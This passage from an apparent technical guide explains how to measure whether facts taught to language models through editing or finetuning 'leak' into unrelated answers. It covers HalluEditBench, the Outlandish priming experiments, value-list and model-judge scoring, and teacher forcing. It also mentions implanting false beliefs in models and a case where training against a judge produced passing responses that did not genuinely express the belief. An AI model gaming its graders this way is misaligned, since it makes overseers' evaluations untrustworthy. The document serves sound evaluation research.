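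These drops in similarity are not directly comparable with the drops in accuracy. The original model scores 100 on similarity by definition. An edited model loses similarity points whenever it rewords a correct answer, but it loses points on MMLU only when it chooses a wrong option. A 16.56-point drop in similarity therefore does not mean that leakage has altered 16.56% of the answers.

The ranking of the methods is more informative. After the UnKEBench edits, AnyEdit had the lowest MMLU accuracy of the seven methods but the highest similarity in meaning. The finetuning recipe that Xiong and colleagues recommend had the highest MMLU accuracy but the second-lowest similarity, so someone who picked a method by its MMLU score would have made almost the opposite choice from someone who used the purpose-built test.

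MMLU was unlikely to detect leakage well, because the taught value will seldom be among the four options, so the model usually can't give the answer a leak would produce. The test also used only a few MMLU questions per edit. MMLU is still useful for checking whether training has damaged a model's general ability, but a steady score is weak evidence that a fact hasn't leaked.

### Results depend on the model and the subject area

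The ranking of methods on purpose-built questions varies across settings. HalluEditBench, a benchmark that Huang, Chen and colleagues built from facts that models got wrong, uses locality questions that keep the subject of each fact but change the relation. In their example, the edit corrects the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, and the locality question asks who its chief executive is. The locality score is the share of answers that stay the same after the edit.

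They tested seven methods on about 2,000 corrections for each of three models, across nine domains such as art, business and places. Most scores were low. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, five of the seven methods left fewer than 40% of the answers unchanged. The exceptions were FT-M, a finetuning method, and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt.

LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, came second for locality on Llama2-7B and second from last on Mistral. FT-M came first on both. The limited finetuning from the CounterFact+ test kept around 60% of the business answers on Llama2-7B and almost none on Mistral. Results also varied by subject area within a single method and model. On Llama3-8B, in-context editing kept nearly 80% of answers about places but only about 50% of those about art.

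Part of this variation may have nothing to do with leakage. The score counts any changed answer, even a change from one wrong answer to another, and the benchmark picks facts that the model got wrong. A model that is wrong about one property of an obscure painting may also be guessing at the others. Checking first that the original model answers the locality questions correctly and consistently would help separate leaks from changed guesses. Even so, a method that leaks little in one model may leak more in another, and results from questions about places may not hold for questions about art.

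### Random samples and searches

A tester can draw questions at random or search for the ones most likely to leak. Suppose 10,000 questions meet the conditions and a taught fact has altered the answers to 100 of them, or 1%. A random sample of 200 will contain about two affected questions, and 13% of such samples will contain none. A search that concentrates on close neighbours might collect 200 questions of which 60 are affected. This gives the tester far more cases to study, but the 30% share is not an estimate of the leak rate across all 10,000 questions, because the search favoured questions likely to be affected.

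A published leakage rate means little unless the reader knows how the questions were chosen. Testing with neighbourhood prompts is a kind of search, because researchers chose those prompts where damage was likely. A random sample gives a rate only for the collection it came from, and a collection of trivia questions may be nothing like the questions users ask.

The two approaches can be combined if the tester records how many eligible questions each group contains. Say that 500 of the 10,000 questions are close to the taught fact and 9,500 are distant. The tester samples 100 from each group and finds 12 leaks among the close questions and 1 among the distant ones. Simply pooling them gives 13 leaks in 200, or 6.5%. Weighting each group by its real size gives

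0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.55%

which is a much better estimate for the whole collection, though the distant group's share of it rests on a single leak.

### Predicting which answers will change

A search for leaks works better if the tester can predict where they will occur. The most direct way to find them is to run the trained model on every available question, but this takes a lot of compute for a large collection, especially if it has to be repeated for every taught fact. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) therefore forecasts which examples the model got right before a single update but will get wrong after it.

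Gradients are a natural basis for a forecast. The gradient of an answer's log-probability points in the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that probability fastest. Suppose that training takes one small step of size η along the gradient of the taught answer, g_taught. The log-probability of some other answer, with gradient g_other, then changes by approximately

η (g_taught · g_other)

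so the two answers rise together if they depend on the same weights in the same way. Qin and colleagues built an indicator called GradSim on a similar idea. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for two facts, and they calculate it from the model's original answers.

In tests with ROME and MEMIT on the questions of Cohen and colleagues, using GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, GradSim correlated strongly with how well the change had spread to questions whose answers should change, with a coefficient of up to 0.85. For questions whose answers should stay the same, there was no significant correlation. The tests therefore link GradSim to the intended consequences of a change, but not to leakage.

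This may be because GradSim compares the original fact with the known answer, while a leak depends on how far training raises the leak answer. Another of their results fits this explanation. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, they asked about his language, and the wrong answer "Syria" had a much higher gradient similarity than the right answer, "Arabic". Calculating the similarity for the leak answer might predict leakage better, but this is a guess. This calculation would also be worth trying with finetuning, since ROME and MEMIT do not train the whole model by following its gradient.

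Huang, Liu and colleagues found more promising signs of which facts an edit will damage. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J and tested neighbouring facts that should have survived. On average, the model went from right to wrong on 64.7% of them. This damage was only weakly associated with a measure of how strongly facts were already tied together in the model's parameters. It was more common when the edited fact and its neighbours had similar internal vectors, and the clearest sign was how densely the neighbours were packed together. These are correlations across naturally occurring facts, so they don't show that density causes the damage.

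Calculating the similarity between internal vectors also takes little compute. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* uses this similarity to estimate which facts are entangled. The method needs only one partial run of the model for each fact, while GradSim needs a full gradient. Another possible predictor is how probable the taught word was before training. All such predictions only help the tester choose questions, and the tester still has to ask the trained model those questions before counting any leaks.

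### Building a question set

The following procedure puts these points together. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. Write out the full taught fact, including any background in the training documents. List the taught value and other likely leak answers, such as "Italy" and "the Tiber" for a tower in Rome.
2. Write about 100 candidate questions for each of the four degrees of closeness. Cover several subject areas. Separately, draw a few hundred at random from a collection that resembles what users will ask.
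3. Ask several people to remove any question on which the taught fact bears, and set aside those they disagree about.
4. Remove questions whose correct answer is also a leak answer. Label those with no plausible leak answer, so that they don't dilute the results for the others.
5. Put each question to the original model in five wordings, several times each. Keep the questions that it consistently gets right, then ask them again to obtain a baseline.
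6. Prepare two versions of every question, one on its own and one after a sentence that mentions the taught fact. Ask the original model both.
7. Split the questions into a development set and a held-back set. Keep all questions about the same subject together, because a reworded copy in the other set would defeat the purpose.
8. Use predictions or trial and error to find more vulnerable questions, but only with the development set. Report what they reveal as cases, separately from the rate in the random sample.

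The people who tune the training should see only the development set. They will try different learning rates, document mixtures and numbers of steps, and keep the settings that leak least on the questions they have. Some of that improvement will be specific to those questions. This risk is greater with methods that take a list of facts to protect as input, such as the one proposed by Huang, Liu and colleagues. Questions about the listed facts can't measure how well such a method protects anything else.

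The same goes for questions that appear in the training data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* describes a training set that mixed well-known facts with new ones, and a separate group of well-known facts that were left out of training. Only the separate group could show whether the model had kept its older knowledge. In a leakage test, someone outside the training team should keep the held-back questions and run them once, after the team has chosen a final model. If the team then uses the results to change the training, it will need new questions for the next test.

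## Measuring how much likelier a taught word becomes

A tester can detect leaks by comparing the probability that the model gives to the taught value on the probe questions before and after teaching. Reading the model's answers will miss many small leaks, because a taught value can become a hundred times more likely and still be too rare to turn up. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) compared probabilities this way on a large scale at Google DeepMind in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They call the effect priming, a psychology term for the way exposure to one thing influences a person's response to a related one.

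### The Outlandish dataset

Most tests of model editing use short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Sun and colleagues wanted more varied material, so they used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to produce 1,320 short texts. They named the collection Outlandish. Each text contains one of 12 keywords:

| Theme | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Colours | mauve, vermilion, purple |
| Places | Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada |
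| Jobs | nutritionist, electrician, teacher |
| Foods | ramen, haggis, spaghetti |

Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories that run roughly from the ordinary to the bizarre. The first four categories are true facts told at length, true facts told briefly, boring stories and rambling stories. The next six are encyclopedia-style reports of invented discoveries, stories crowded with characters, a friend's wild claims, fantastical stories, claims about imaginary lands and articles full of falsehoods. The last is fantastical stories with their words in random order.

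One of the brief factual texts ends with the statement that most states require a degree to become a teacher. In one of the false articles, a compass measures a geyser's temperature, and its needle points to the nearest haggis. Another text begins with cold air building up inside hurricanes and ends with the claim that "the feeling of joy is most often associated with the color vermilion".

The keyword serves as the taught value, although many of the texts teach nothing false and the scrambled ones state nothing. Each keyword appears in 110 texts, so the researchers could compare how different contexts affect the spread of the same word.

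### Training on one text at a time

A model trains in small batches of examples, adjusting its weights after each batch. Sun and colleagues used batches of eight and replaced one of the eight examples with an Outlandish text. They inserted the same text into 20 consecutive batches when the other examples came from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, and usually into 40 when the other examples came from Wikipedia. They then tested the model and repeated the procedure separately for the next text.

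They tested the full set of 1,320 texts under ten conditions, one of which put the text in the prompt instead of training on it. The models came from three families: Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma, and Meta's Llama. They used two sizes of PaLM 2 and an instruction-trained version. The Gemma and Llama models were small by current standards, with about two billion and seven billion weights respectively. The teaching was also much lighter than in SDF.

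### The priming score and the memorisation score

To test for leakage, Sun and colleagues wrote unfinished sentences on the same theme as the keyword. For vermilion, these included "The color of polluted water is". They call them thematic prefixes, and they serve as probe questions. The priming score compares the keyword's probability after each prefix before and after training:

priming score = average over prefixes of [P_after(keyword | prefix) / P_before(keyword | prefix)]

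Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.001 to 0.02 after the prefix about water, and from 0.002 to 0.01 after one about sand. The ratios are 20 and 5, and the priming score is their average, 12.5. A score of 1 would mean no change on average.

The memorisation score is the same kind of ratio, but it uses the training text itself. If c is everything in the text that comes before the keyword, then

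memorisation score = P_after(keyword | c) / P_before(keyword | c)

Both scores matter, because a model that learned nothing from the text would also have a priming score close to 1.

The method has some advantages over reading answers. The tester gets the exact probability from one run of the model per prefix, and doesn't need to sample thousands of answers to detect a rare word. The tester also doesn't need a judge or even a known answer. Polluted water, for instance, has no single correct colour, but the tester can still see whether "vermilion" has become likelier.

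Since the baseline is the model before any training, the score also includes any effect the other seven examples in each batch had on the keyword's probability. This is probably a small problem here, because every text was mixed with the same kind of ordinary material and many of the texts produced very little priming.

### Where the keywords turned up

After training on the text about joy, the model used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. One completion kept a sensible colour and added the leaked one, describing polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". In other cases, "vermilion" replaced a word the original model had strongly favoured, such as "gray" for sand.

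Sun and colleagues found some priming across themes, but it was much weaker than within a theme. A text about vermilion affected prefixes about countries or jobs far less than prefixes about colors. Testing only with questions about other themes would therefore have greatly underestimated the leak.

The theme itself may not be responsible, because the texts also share wording. The text about joy contains "the color vermilion", and the prefixes about sand and water also contain "color". Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, separated the effects of wording and meaning. They trained models on facts about invented people, such as what each person had studied at university. When all the training facts of one kind were new to a model, its accuracy on facts of that kind it already knew fell by more than half compared with a model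 trained only on familiar facts. When they varied the wording of the tasks, errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training material, and similarity of meaning mattered less.

Dang and colleagues counted answers that did not exactly match the correct one, so their result concerns wrong answers in general rather than the spread of one particular word. It is still a good reason to vary the wording of probe questions. A tester could use "Most beaches look" alongside "The color of sand is" to keep the theme but drop the shared word.

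### Predicting priming before training

Sun and colleagues' main finding is that, before training a model on a text, they could predict how much the text would prime it. They took eight simple measurements, including the text's length, its readability and how well the model predicted the text as a whole. The probability that the original model gave to the keyword at its place in the text correlated most consistently with priming. Keywords with lower probabilities spread more after training.

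The text caused priming when the keyword's probability was below roughly 1 in 1,000, and very little when it was above that. The pattern held for different keywords and in all three model families.

Differences in starting probability cannot be the only cause of this pattern, because it also appears among the 110 texts that share a keyword. Those texts have the same prefixes and starting probabilities, so only their probabilities after training can differ. Comparisons between keywords are less reliable because a lower starting probability makes a large ratio easier to reach. "Vermilion", for example, is a rarer word than "purple", so it probably starts with a lower probability everywhere.

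This method predicts which texts will leak but not which questions they will affect, so it complements the methods that compare gradients or internal vectors. It may be less useful for false facts. A model that knows where the Eiffel Tower is would presumably give "Rome" a probability well below 1 in 1,000, as it probably would for most falsehoods about famous subjects. The threshold would then class them all as risky without distinguishing between them.

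In one experiment, the relationship between probability and priming was already clear after the model had seen the text only three times. The researchers had included the text in one of every 20 batches, so the model had also trained on hundreds of other examples by then. The relationship held when they varied the spacing from every batch to one batch in 50.

Sun and colleagues then trained a model on two texts at once, each with a keyword from a different theme. Each text caused about as much priming as it did alone, and the usual relationship held for both. This is encouraging for teaching several facts together, but they call the experiment initial, and it did not include two facts on the same theme. A model taught both that joy is vermilion and that sadness is mauve might behave differently when asked what color sand is.

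The relationship between the keyword's probability and priming was much weaker when the text was placed in the prompt instead of being used to train the model, but it was still visible for some keywords, such as "electrician".

### Why surprising words spread

One possible explanation is that an unexpected word needs a bigger change in probability. To make a word almost certain, training has to multiply a starting probability of 0.1 by about 10, and one of 0.00001 by about 100,000. If a larger change at the keyword's place in the text also causes a larger change in other sentences, surprising texts will cause more priming.

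Sun and colleagues tested this by tracking both scores through the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, priming rose together with memorisation, as the explanation predicts, but in Llama and Gemma it did not, even though surprising words spread more in those models too. The explanation is incomplete at best, and the researchers say they still don't understand the mechanism.

An earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), makes the puzzle harder. It used a first, much smaller version of Outlandish, with five false facts in about 200 phrasings each. One was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago on a space toilet. After learning this, a model with eight billion weights used "79" when completing sentences about how fast mammals run, how far they travelled and their DNA.

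For comparison, they wrote sensible paragraphs with the same keywords, and they scrambled the words of the false ones. Both versions caused much less priming. The result for the sensible paragraphs fits the later finding, since their keywords were easier to predict. The scrambled paragraphs fit it less well, because a word in a random sequence should also be hard to predict. This comparison used only three prompts, so it is weak evidence against a pattern that later held across 1,320 texts. But it suggests that a word may spread more when it is part of a coherent claim.

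The false facts also lasted much longer than the sensible and scrambled versions. The model still recalled keywords from a false fact 10,000 training steps after it had last trained on that fact. Further training may therefore not remove a false fact.

### Rewriting the text to reduce the surprise

If a keyword spreads because it is unexpected, making it more expected should reduce the spread. Sun and colleagues tried this with what they call the stepping-stone strategy:

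1. Find a text whose keyword has a very low probability.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the text with the same content, but to lead up to the keyword with explanations and a closely related word.
3. Keep the keyword itself to a single use at the end.
4. Train on the rewritten text.

One original text claimed that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as a bright red-orange, so the word "vermilion" is no longer very surprising when it appears later.

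They applied this to the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in total. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the memorisation score showed that the models still learned the original text. Because they had picked the most extreme texts, some of the fall could have come from chance variation between training runs. But they also tried rephrasing the text, reordering it, and spelling out the consequences of the false claim, and each of these reduced priming less. This makes it more likely that the keyword's probability matters.

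The banana example also shows what the priming score might miss. The rewritten text moves some of the surprise from "vermilion" to "red-orange". If the model then began to describe polluted water as red-orange, that would still be a leak, but the score measures only "vermilion". Part of the measured improvement could therefore be a change in which word leaks.

### Undoing the largest weight changes

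The other remedy leaves the text alone and alters the result of training. Sun and colleagues call it ignore-topk:

1. Save the weights before training on the text.
2. Train as usual, then subtract the old weights from the new ones to find how far each weight moved.
3. Within each group of weights, select the 8% that changed most and set them back to their old values.
4. Keep all the other changes.

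Sun and colleagues found this by accident. Other researchers had shown that keeping a small share of the largest changes is often enough to preserve what a model has learned. When Sun and colleagues kept only the top 15%, the model retained both the text and the priming. They then kept a slice of smaller changes instead, and priming fell, which led them to try discarding the largest changes and keeping the rest. Discarding the top 4% had only a mild effect, so they settled on 8%.

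| Model | Median fall in priming, rewritten text | Median fall in priming, largest changes undone |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma 2B | 50% | about 70% |
| Llama 7B | 50% | about 50% |

Memorisation stayed largely intact in all three models. The researchers also checked how well PaLM 2 predicted ordinary Wikipedia text and found no loss. They don't know why the method works.

The 2024 study had used almost the opposite procedure to remove unwanted facts. In a training run that included an occasional false fact, the researchers discarded the smallest 85% of the weight changes from each 500 steps. The model kept nearly all of what it had learned from the main task but lost the false fact, so the procedure is not useful for teaching a fact without leakage. In the same study, discarding the largest 20% of the changes that came from a false fact also erased the fact. The models and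 texts differed, but the share to discard probably needs tuning for each case, with a check that the model still knows what it was meant to learn.

A priming score of 1, not 0, means no leakage, so these percentages need careful interpretation. A 75% fall from 4 to 1 would remove all the priming, but a 75% fall from 100 to 25 would still leave the keyword 25 times as likely as before, on average.

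### How averaging ratios can mislead

A ratio treats a change between two tiny probabilities in the same way as a change between two large ones. Here is an invented case with two prefixes:

| Prefix | Before | After | Ratio | Expected uses of the word in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100 | From 0.01 to 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 | From 2,000 to 6,000 |

The priming score is the mean of 100 and 3, or 51.5. Almost all of it comes from prefix A, even though the model still hardly ever uses the word there. The serious leak is at prefix B, where 4,000 more answers out of 10,000 now contain the word. A model that always picks the most likely word might have gone from never using it after prefix B to always using it.

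Suppose a remedy completely removes the leak at B but leaves A unchanged. The score falls only from 51.5 to 50.5, so the remedy looks useless. A different remedy that removes the leak at A but leaves B unchanged would lower the score to 2, a fall of 96%, even though nearly all of the contaminated answers remain.

The starting probability also limits how high a ratio can go. At prefix B the word starts at 0.20 and can't rise above 1, so its ratio can't exceed 5. At prefix A the limit is a million. Sun and colleagues take the logarithm of the final score when they calculate correlations. This makes the numbers easier to plot but doesn't help with this problem, because the ratios have already been averaged.

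Sun and colleagues also measured priming in the text PaLM 2 writes. They had it write ten tokens after each prefix, choosing words in proportion to their probabilities, and counted how often the keyword appeared. Texts with a less probable keyword again caused more priming by this count. They also show cases where the keyword became more probable than an answer the model had previously been confident in. These results are good evidence that the leak affects what the model writes, rather than only shifting tiny probabilities, and that the main pattern isn't a product of the ratio.

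But a correlation across many texts can't be used to convert a single score into a number of contaminated answers. The reported results for the two remedies also use the ratio, not the count of written words. The sampling test would be worth repeating on models that had undergone each remedy.

A tester can avoid most of the trouble by publishing the probabilities before and after training for every prefix. If a single number is necessary, the average rise in probability is easier to interpret. In the example it is about 0.20, so roughly 20 more answers in every 100 would contain the word if both prefixes came up equally often. The ratio is still useful as an early warning because it can reveal a growing leak that has not yet changed any answers.

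### Words the score does not follow

These probabilities describe only one word, however well they are summarized. After training on the text about joy, a model might start to call sand scarlet or red, while the probability of "vermilion" might not change. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that future work could extend priming to synonyms, broader terms and related words.

They also report that priming correlates with locality, but this is little evidence that measuring a single word is enough to detect leaks that take another form. They had to adapt locality to free-flowing text, and their version measures how much likelier the keyword becomes in a text after training on a rewording of that text. That is closer to what the editing literature calls generality, and it tracks the same keyword as the priming measure.

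A tester can easily add more words to the list. For vermilion, they could add up the probabilities of "vermilion", "scarlet", "red" and "orange" after each prefix, before and after training. This would catch the model that calls sand scarlet, but the tester still has to think of the words in advance, and an answer of several sentences can go wrong without using any of them. To catch words they didn't foresee, the tester needs to compare the model's entire range of possible outputs. For longer answers, they need to score the whole text.

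## Scoring written answers with value lists and model judges

The simplest way to score a written answer is to search it for the taught value, such as "Rome" in an answer about the Louvre. The search takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and shows which word matched.

### Building the list

One entry per value is rarely enough, because the same value can be written in many ways. If a model has learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the list should include "450 degrees", "four hundred and fifty degrees", the Celsius versions "232°C" and "230°C", and "gas mark 8". For a place, the list should include abbreviations, adjectives and foreign spellings, such as "Roman" and "Roma" for Rome.

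The matching rules need as much care as the list. A search for "450" also finds 450 grams of flour, so the number needs its unit. A search for "rome" that ignores capitals and word boundaries finds "syndrome". Respecting capitals causes errors too. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) report an example in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, where they used text searches to check whether edits had worked. Asked about batteries, a model correctly began with "Lithium", but the expected answer had a small "l", so the search missed it and matched "lithium" in a later sentence.

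Some errors remain however well the tester builds the list. Here are some invented answers to "In which city is the Louvre?", scored by a search for "Rome":

| Answer | Match? | What a careful reader would say |
|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in Rome. | Yes | Leak |
| It is one of Italy's great museums. | No | Leak |
| It is in Florence. | No | Probably a leak |
| It is not in Rome but in Paris. | Yes | Correct |
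| Unlike the Eiffel Tower, which is in Rome, the Louvre is in Paris. | Yes | Correct |
| It is in Paris, a short walk from the Colosseum. | No | Partly correct, partly a leak |

Adding "Italy" and "Florence" to the list would catch two of the missed answers. But the Louvre owns the Mona Lisa, which Leonardo da Vinci began in Florence, so a good answer about the museum could easily contain both words. Every addition catches some leaks but also creates some false matches. The number of matches is therefore a safe minimum for the number of leaks only after someone has removed the false matches.

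The answer that mentions the Eiffel Tower repeats the taught fact, which the model was supposed to learn, and then answers the question about the Louvre correctly. Such answers will be common when the tester puts a sentence about the taught fact before the question. The answer "Not in Rome but in Paris" is a little different, because the original model would have had no reason to mention Rome. A tester who decided beforehand to track stray mentions can record it, but separately from wrong answers.

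Longer answers produce more accidental matches. Pohl and colleagues had models write 64 tokens per question, then rated 200 examples by hand. The search missed few correct answers once a model had written at least 10 tokens, but false matches became more common beyond 30. For example, an edited model had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", and the expected answer was "Rome". It wrote that De Gasperi worked in the Italian Parliament and, several sentences later, that he was born in Rome. The search counted the birthplace as a correct answer. The researchers deliberately chose many examples in which the match came late, so their sample is better for showing how these errors arise than for estimating how often they occur.

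A tester could instead search for the known answer and count its absence as a leak. This would catch "Florence", but it would also flag every correct answer that was worded differently. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any editing. A judge found that about a third of the model's answers agreed with the dataset's. A strict version of the search, which required the dataset's exact wording, passed only about 0.5% of those. A model that writes "MIT" fails such a test if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

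### Mixed answers

A written answer can contain the known answer, a leak, both, or neither, and each case needs its own label. For example, an answer might put the Louvre in Paris and also near the Colosseum. With only two labels, a grader would have to either mark it correct and miss the leak, or mark it as a leak and group it with answers that got the city wrong.

Suppose 100 answers divide into 82 correct, 6 leaks, 7 mixed and 5 neither. The leakage rate is 6% if only complete leaks count and 13% if mixed answers count too. Publishing all four counts lets readers choose which rate to use. The five answers in the "neither" category are also worth reading, since they could include refusals, nonsense and leaks that nobody expected.

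The number of mixed answers a tester finds depends on how much of each answer the tester reads. *The Mirage of Model Editing* describes edited models that gave the right answer and then continued with repetitive, irrelevant or incorrect text. Asked about when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model gave the expected answer, "April 1st", and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting the answer off at the length of the expected one would have hidden this error.

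### Asking another model to judge

A model judge can detect that "one of Italy's great museums" puts the Louvre in the wrong country and that "not in Rome but in Paris" doesn't. In the simplest design, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and marks the model's answer correct or incorrect. *The Mirage of Model Editing* uses GPT-4o-mini this way. For a leakage test, the limitation is that the verdict doesn't show why an answer is wrong, so "Rome" and "I don't know" would both be marked incorrect.

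Sutradhar and Roger used a different design in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, with judge instructions taken from earlier work on implanted beliefs. They gave the judge model two descriptions, one of the real world and one of a world where the false fact is true, without saying which was real. The judge then labelled the answer as fitting the false world, fitting the true world, or ambiguous.

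In this design, the judge compares an answer with two descriptions and doesn't have to give its own opinion of the facts. A judge that marks answers right or wrong may rely on its stored knowledge, which could be out of date or mistaken, and may be harsher on claims it has been told are false. The comparison avoids some of these problems. It also removes the need for a list of values, since a judge can identify which description an estimate or a piece of code fits better without relying on any particular word.

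Even with the labels withheld, any capable judge model can use the Eiffel Tower's real location to work out which description is false. The judge may also be biased towards whichever description comes first, so it is worth scoring a sample twice, with the order reversed the second time.

A more serious problem for leakage tests is that the answer to a probe question is usually the same in both worlds. For the Louvre, "Paris" fits both descriptions and "Rome" fits neither. The design works unchanged when the question is about the taught fact itself, as in the tests that Sutradhar and Roger ran without the tag. For other probe questions, the tester has to replace the false world with one where the fact has spread too far, such as a world with both the tower and the Louvre in Rome. This requires guessing what a leak would look like, a weakness it shares with value lists.

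The ambiguous label also covers too much. Under the judge's instructions, it applies to vague answers, answers with substantial elements of both worlds, and answers with invented details that match neither. Someone measuring belief can set these aside, but in a leakage test they include the mixed answers and the unexpected leaks, so the judge should have separate labels for them.

A judge also has to be good enough for the job. Pohl and colleagues compared two judges and a plain text search with their human ratings, using answers of 24 tokens from GPT-J. These are the shares of verdicts that agreed with the human raters:

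| Dataset | Mistral-7B as judge | Qwen2.5-32B as judge | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 62.5% | 90.3% | 88.2% |
| CounterFact | 64.7% | 95.5% | 91.7% |
| MQuAKE | 65.4% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| RippleEdits | 75.7% | 90.3% | 89.6% |

The smaller judge was much worse than the text search, and the larger one was only slightly better. Both models are old, and current judges should do better. But the answers were short and the expected values were known, conditions that suit a text search best. A judge's advantage is probably larger for long answers.

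Testers should also avoid tuning a model against the judge used for its final score. Sutradhar and Roger used a judge's verdicts as a reward in training, and in one early version 17% of the responses that passed did not genuinely express the belief. They warn that training against one of their measures makes their evaluations harder to trust. A team that keeps adjusting its documents until a judge detects no leaks could have the same problem.

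### Multiple choice and free answers

Earlier researchers who used SDF measured belief in four ways. They gave the model one multiple-choice test that included the false claim but not the true version, and another that included both. They also asked it open-ended questions about the topic and had a judge decide whether its replies showed belief in the false claim. Finally, they asked it to tell the true version from the false one in its own words.

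These formats can produce very different results for the same model. When the true version was missing from the options, models that had never learned the false claims still chose them about half the time, even when the claims were egregiously false. A tester can learn little about leakage from such a forced choice. If a question about the Louvre's location offers only Rome, Madrid and Vienna, even a model that knows the right answer has to pick a wrong city.

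A later replication taught Llama 3.3 70B that honey spoils. Its baselines were close to zero on almost every test, including that one, so the wording of the options also matters. The trained model chose the false claim about 48% of the time when the true version was also an option, but expressed it in about 78% of open-ended answers. The two tests therefore give different impressions of how well the training worked.

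The replication's main criticism is that the measures can't distinguish belief from pretence. A model that had not been trained on the claim, but was instructed to pretend it was true, scored 100% on all four. This is a serious problem for studying beliefs but a smaller one for measuring leakage, because a user who reads that the Louvre is in Rome is misinformed whether or not the model "believes" it. Still, a high leak score shows only that the answers have changed, not that a false belief has spread.

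For most leakage tests, free answers should provide the main result, since they are closest to what users see and can reveal errors the tester didn't expect. Multiple choice is still an easy way to find questions to examine further, provided the options include both the known answer and the leak answer.

### One answer or many, with or without reasoning

Suppose a model would answer "Paris" 70% of the time and "Rome", the leaked answer, 30% of the time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, would never show the leak. A single answer sampled at random would miss it 70% of the time. Ten sampled answers would show it at least once 97% of the time.

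Counting a question as contaminated if any of its ten answers leaks can exaggerate leakage. If the scorer wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, about 10% of clean questions would be counted as contaminated. Recording the share of each question's answers that leak avoids this, and running the original model the same number of times gives a fair baseline.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning and the answer should be scored separately, because the taught value can appear in the first without reaching the second. For example, a model might mention Rome in its reasoning, then state that the Louvre is in Paris and answer correctly. A search of the whole text would count this as a leak even though the answer doesn't contain one, while a search of only the answer would miss evidence that the model had recalled the taught fact.

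How a scorer treats the model's reasoning can greatly change the result. Sutradhar and Roger count a response as showing belief only if the model never names the prompt as the source of the fact, in its reasoning or its answer. After Qwen3.6-27B was trained on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, about 90% of its responses followed the false fact, but at most 20% did so without naming the prompt as the source.

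### Supplying the correct preceding words

Some tests feed the model the reference answer one token at a time instead of letting it write its own. They check whether the model would have predicted each token from the correct ones before it. This method, called teacher forcing, prevents an early mistake from affecting later predictions.

Suppose the known answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but a leak has changed the model's answer to "California Institute of Technology". Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first word wrong. The test then supplies "Massachusetts", and the model easily predicts the other three words. It scores 75% on a question it would have got wrong if it had written the whole answer itself.

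Liu and colleagues found that this effect can hide the difference the score is meant to measure. On zsRE questions, the unedited model predicted 40.6% of the tokens correctly when its answer agreed with the dataset and 37.6% when it disagreed. A score that differs so little between right and wrong answers is unlikely to reveal a leak.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* reports the best-known evidence that teacher forcing inflates scores. The researchers edited Llama-3-8B with five methods, put a short task instruction before each question, and changed only whether the model received the correct preceding words. Without teacher forcing, ROME's score fell from 93.0% to 85.1%, and the score for WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, fell from 83.8% to 59.2%.

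That comparison covers only the edited facts. For unrelated questions, the researchers changed four things at once: the instruction, teacher forcing, where they cut off the answer, and whether a judge scored it. When they edited Llama-3-8B one fact at a time on their own dataset, the more realistic scoring lowered the share of unrelated answers preserved from 91.7% to 61.0% for the finetuning method FT-M, and from 98.2% to 92.0% for ROME. On CounterFact, the score for WISE rose from 84.7% to 93.1%. More realistic scoring usually revealed more damage to unrelated answers, but because all four things changed together, we can't tell how much of the difference came from teacher forcing.

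### How the metric changes the ranking

The choice of scoring method can decide which way of teaching facts looks best. Pohl and colleagues edited GPT-J with 16 facts at a time and scored the results on CounterFact in three ways. They compared the probabilities of the old and new answers, checked the expected answer token by token with teacher forcing, and searched 20 tokens of generated text:

| Method | Two-answer comparison | Token by token | Search of written text |
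|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.6% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| Relevant facts retrieved into the prompt | 80.0% | 36.5% | 50.5% |
| All facts in the prompt | 79.4% | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| LoRA | 68.8% | 35.6% | 44.2% |
| No editing | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.0% |

MEMIT ranked first on CounterFact's usual two-answer comparison, third on the text search and last on the token test. It ranked the same on all three with GPT-2 XL. These rankings don't reflect leakage alone, because the dataset's questions include rewordings of the taught facts as well as questions about neighbours. But the neighbourhood score is based on the same two-answer comparison, so it is risky to choose a method by that score without reading any answers.

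On Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits benchmark, the choice of metric affected whether editing seemed worthwhile. The unedited GPT-J scored lower than every edited version under the token test but higher than all of them under the text search, at 54.3% against 53.7% for the best editing method. Some of the benchmark's questions check whether a model has kept what it knew, and the unedited model passes those by design.

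### Checking the scorer by hand

Whatever the scoring method, someone should compare its verdicts with those of careful human readers. A workable procedure is:

1. Define the labels in writing, with examples of difficult answers, before anyone sees the results.
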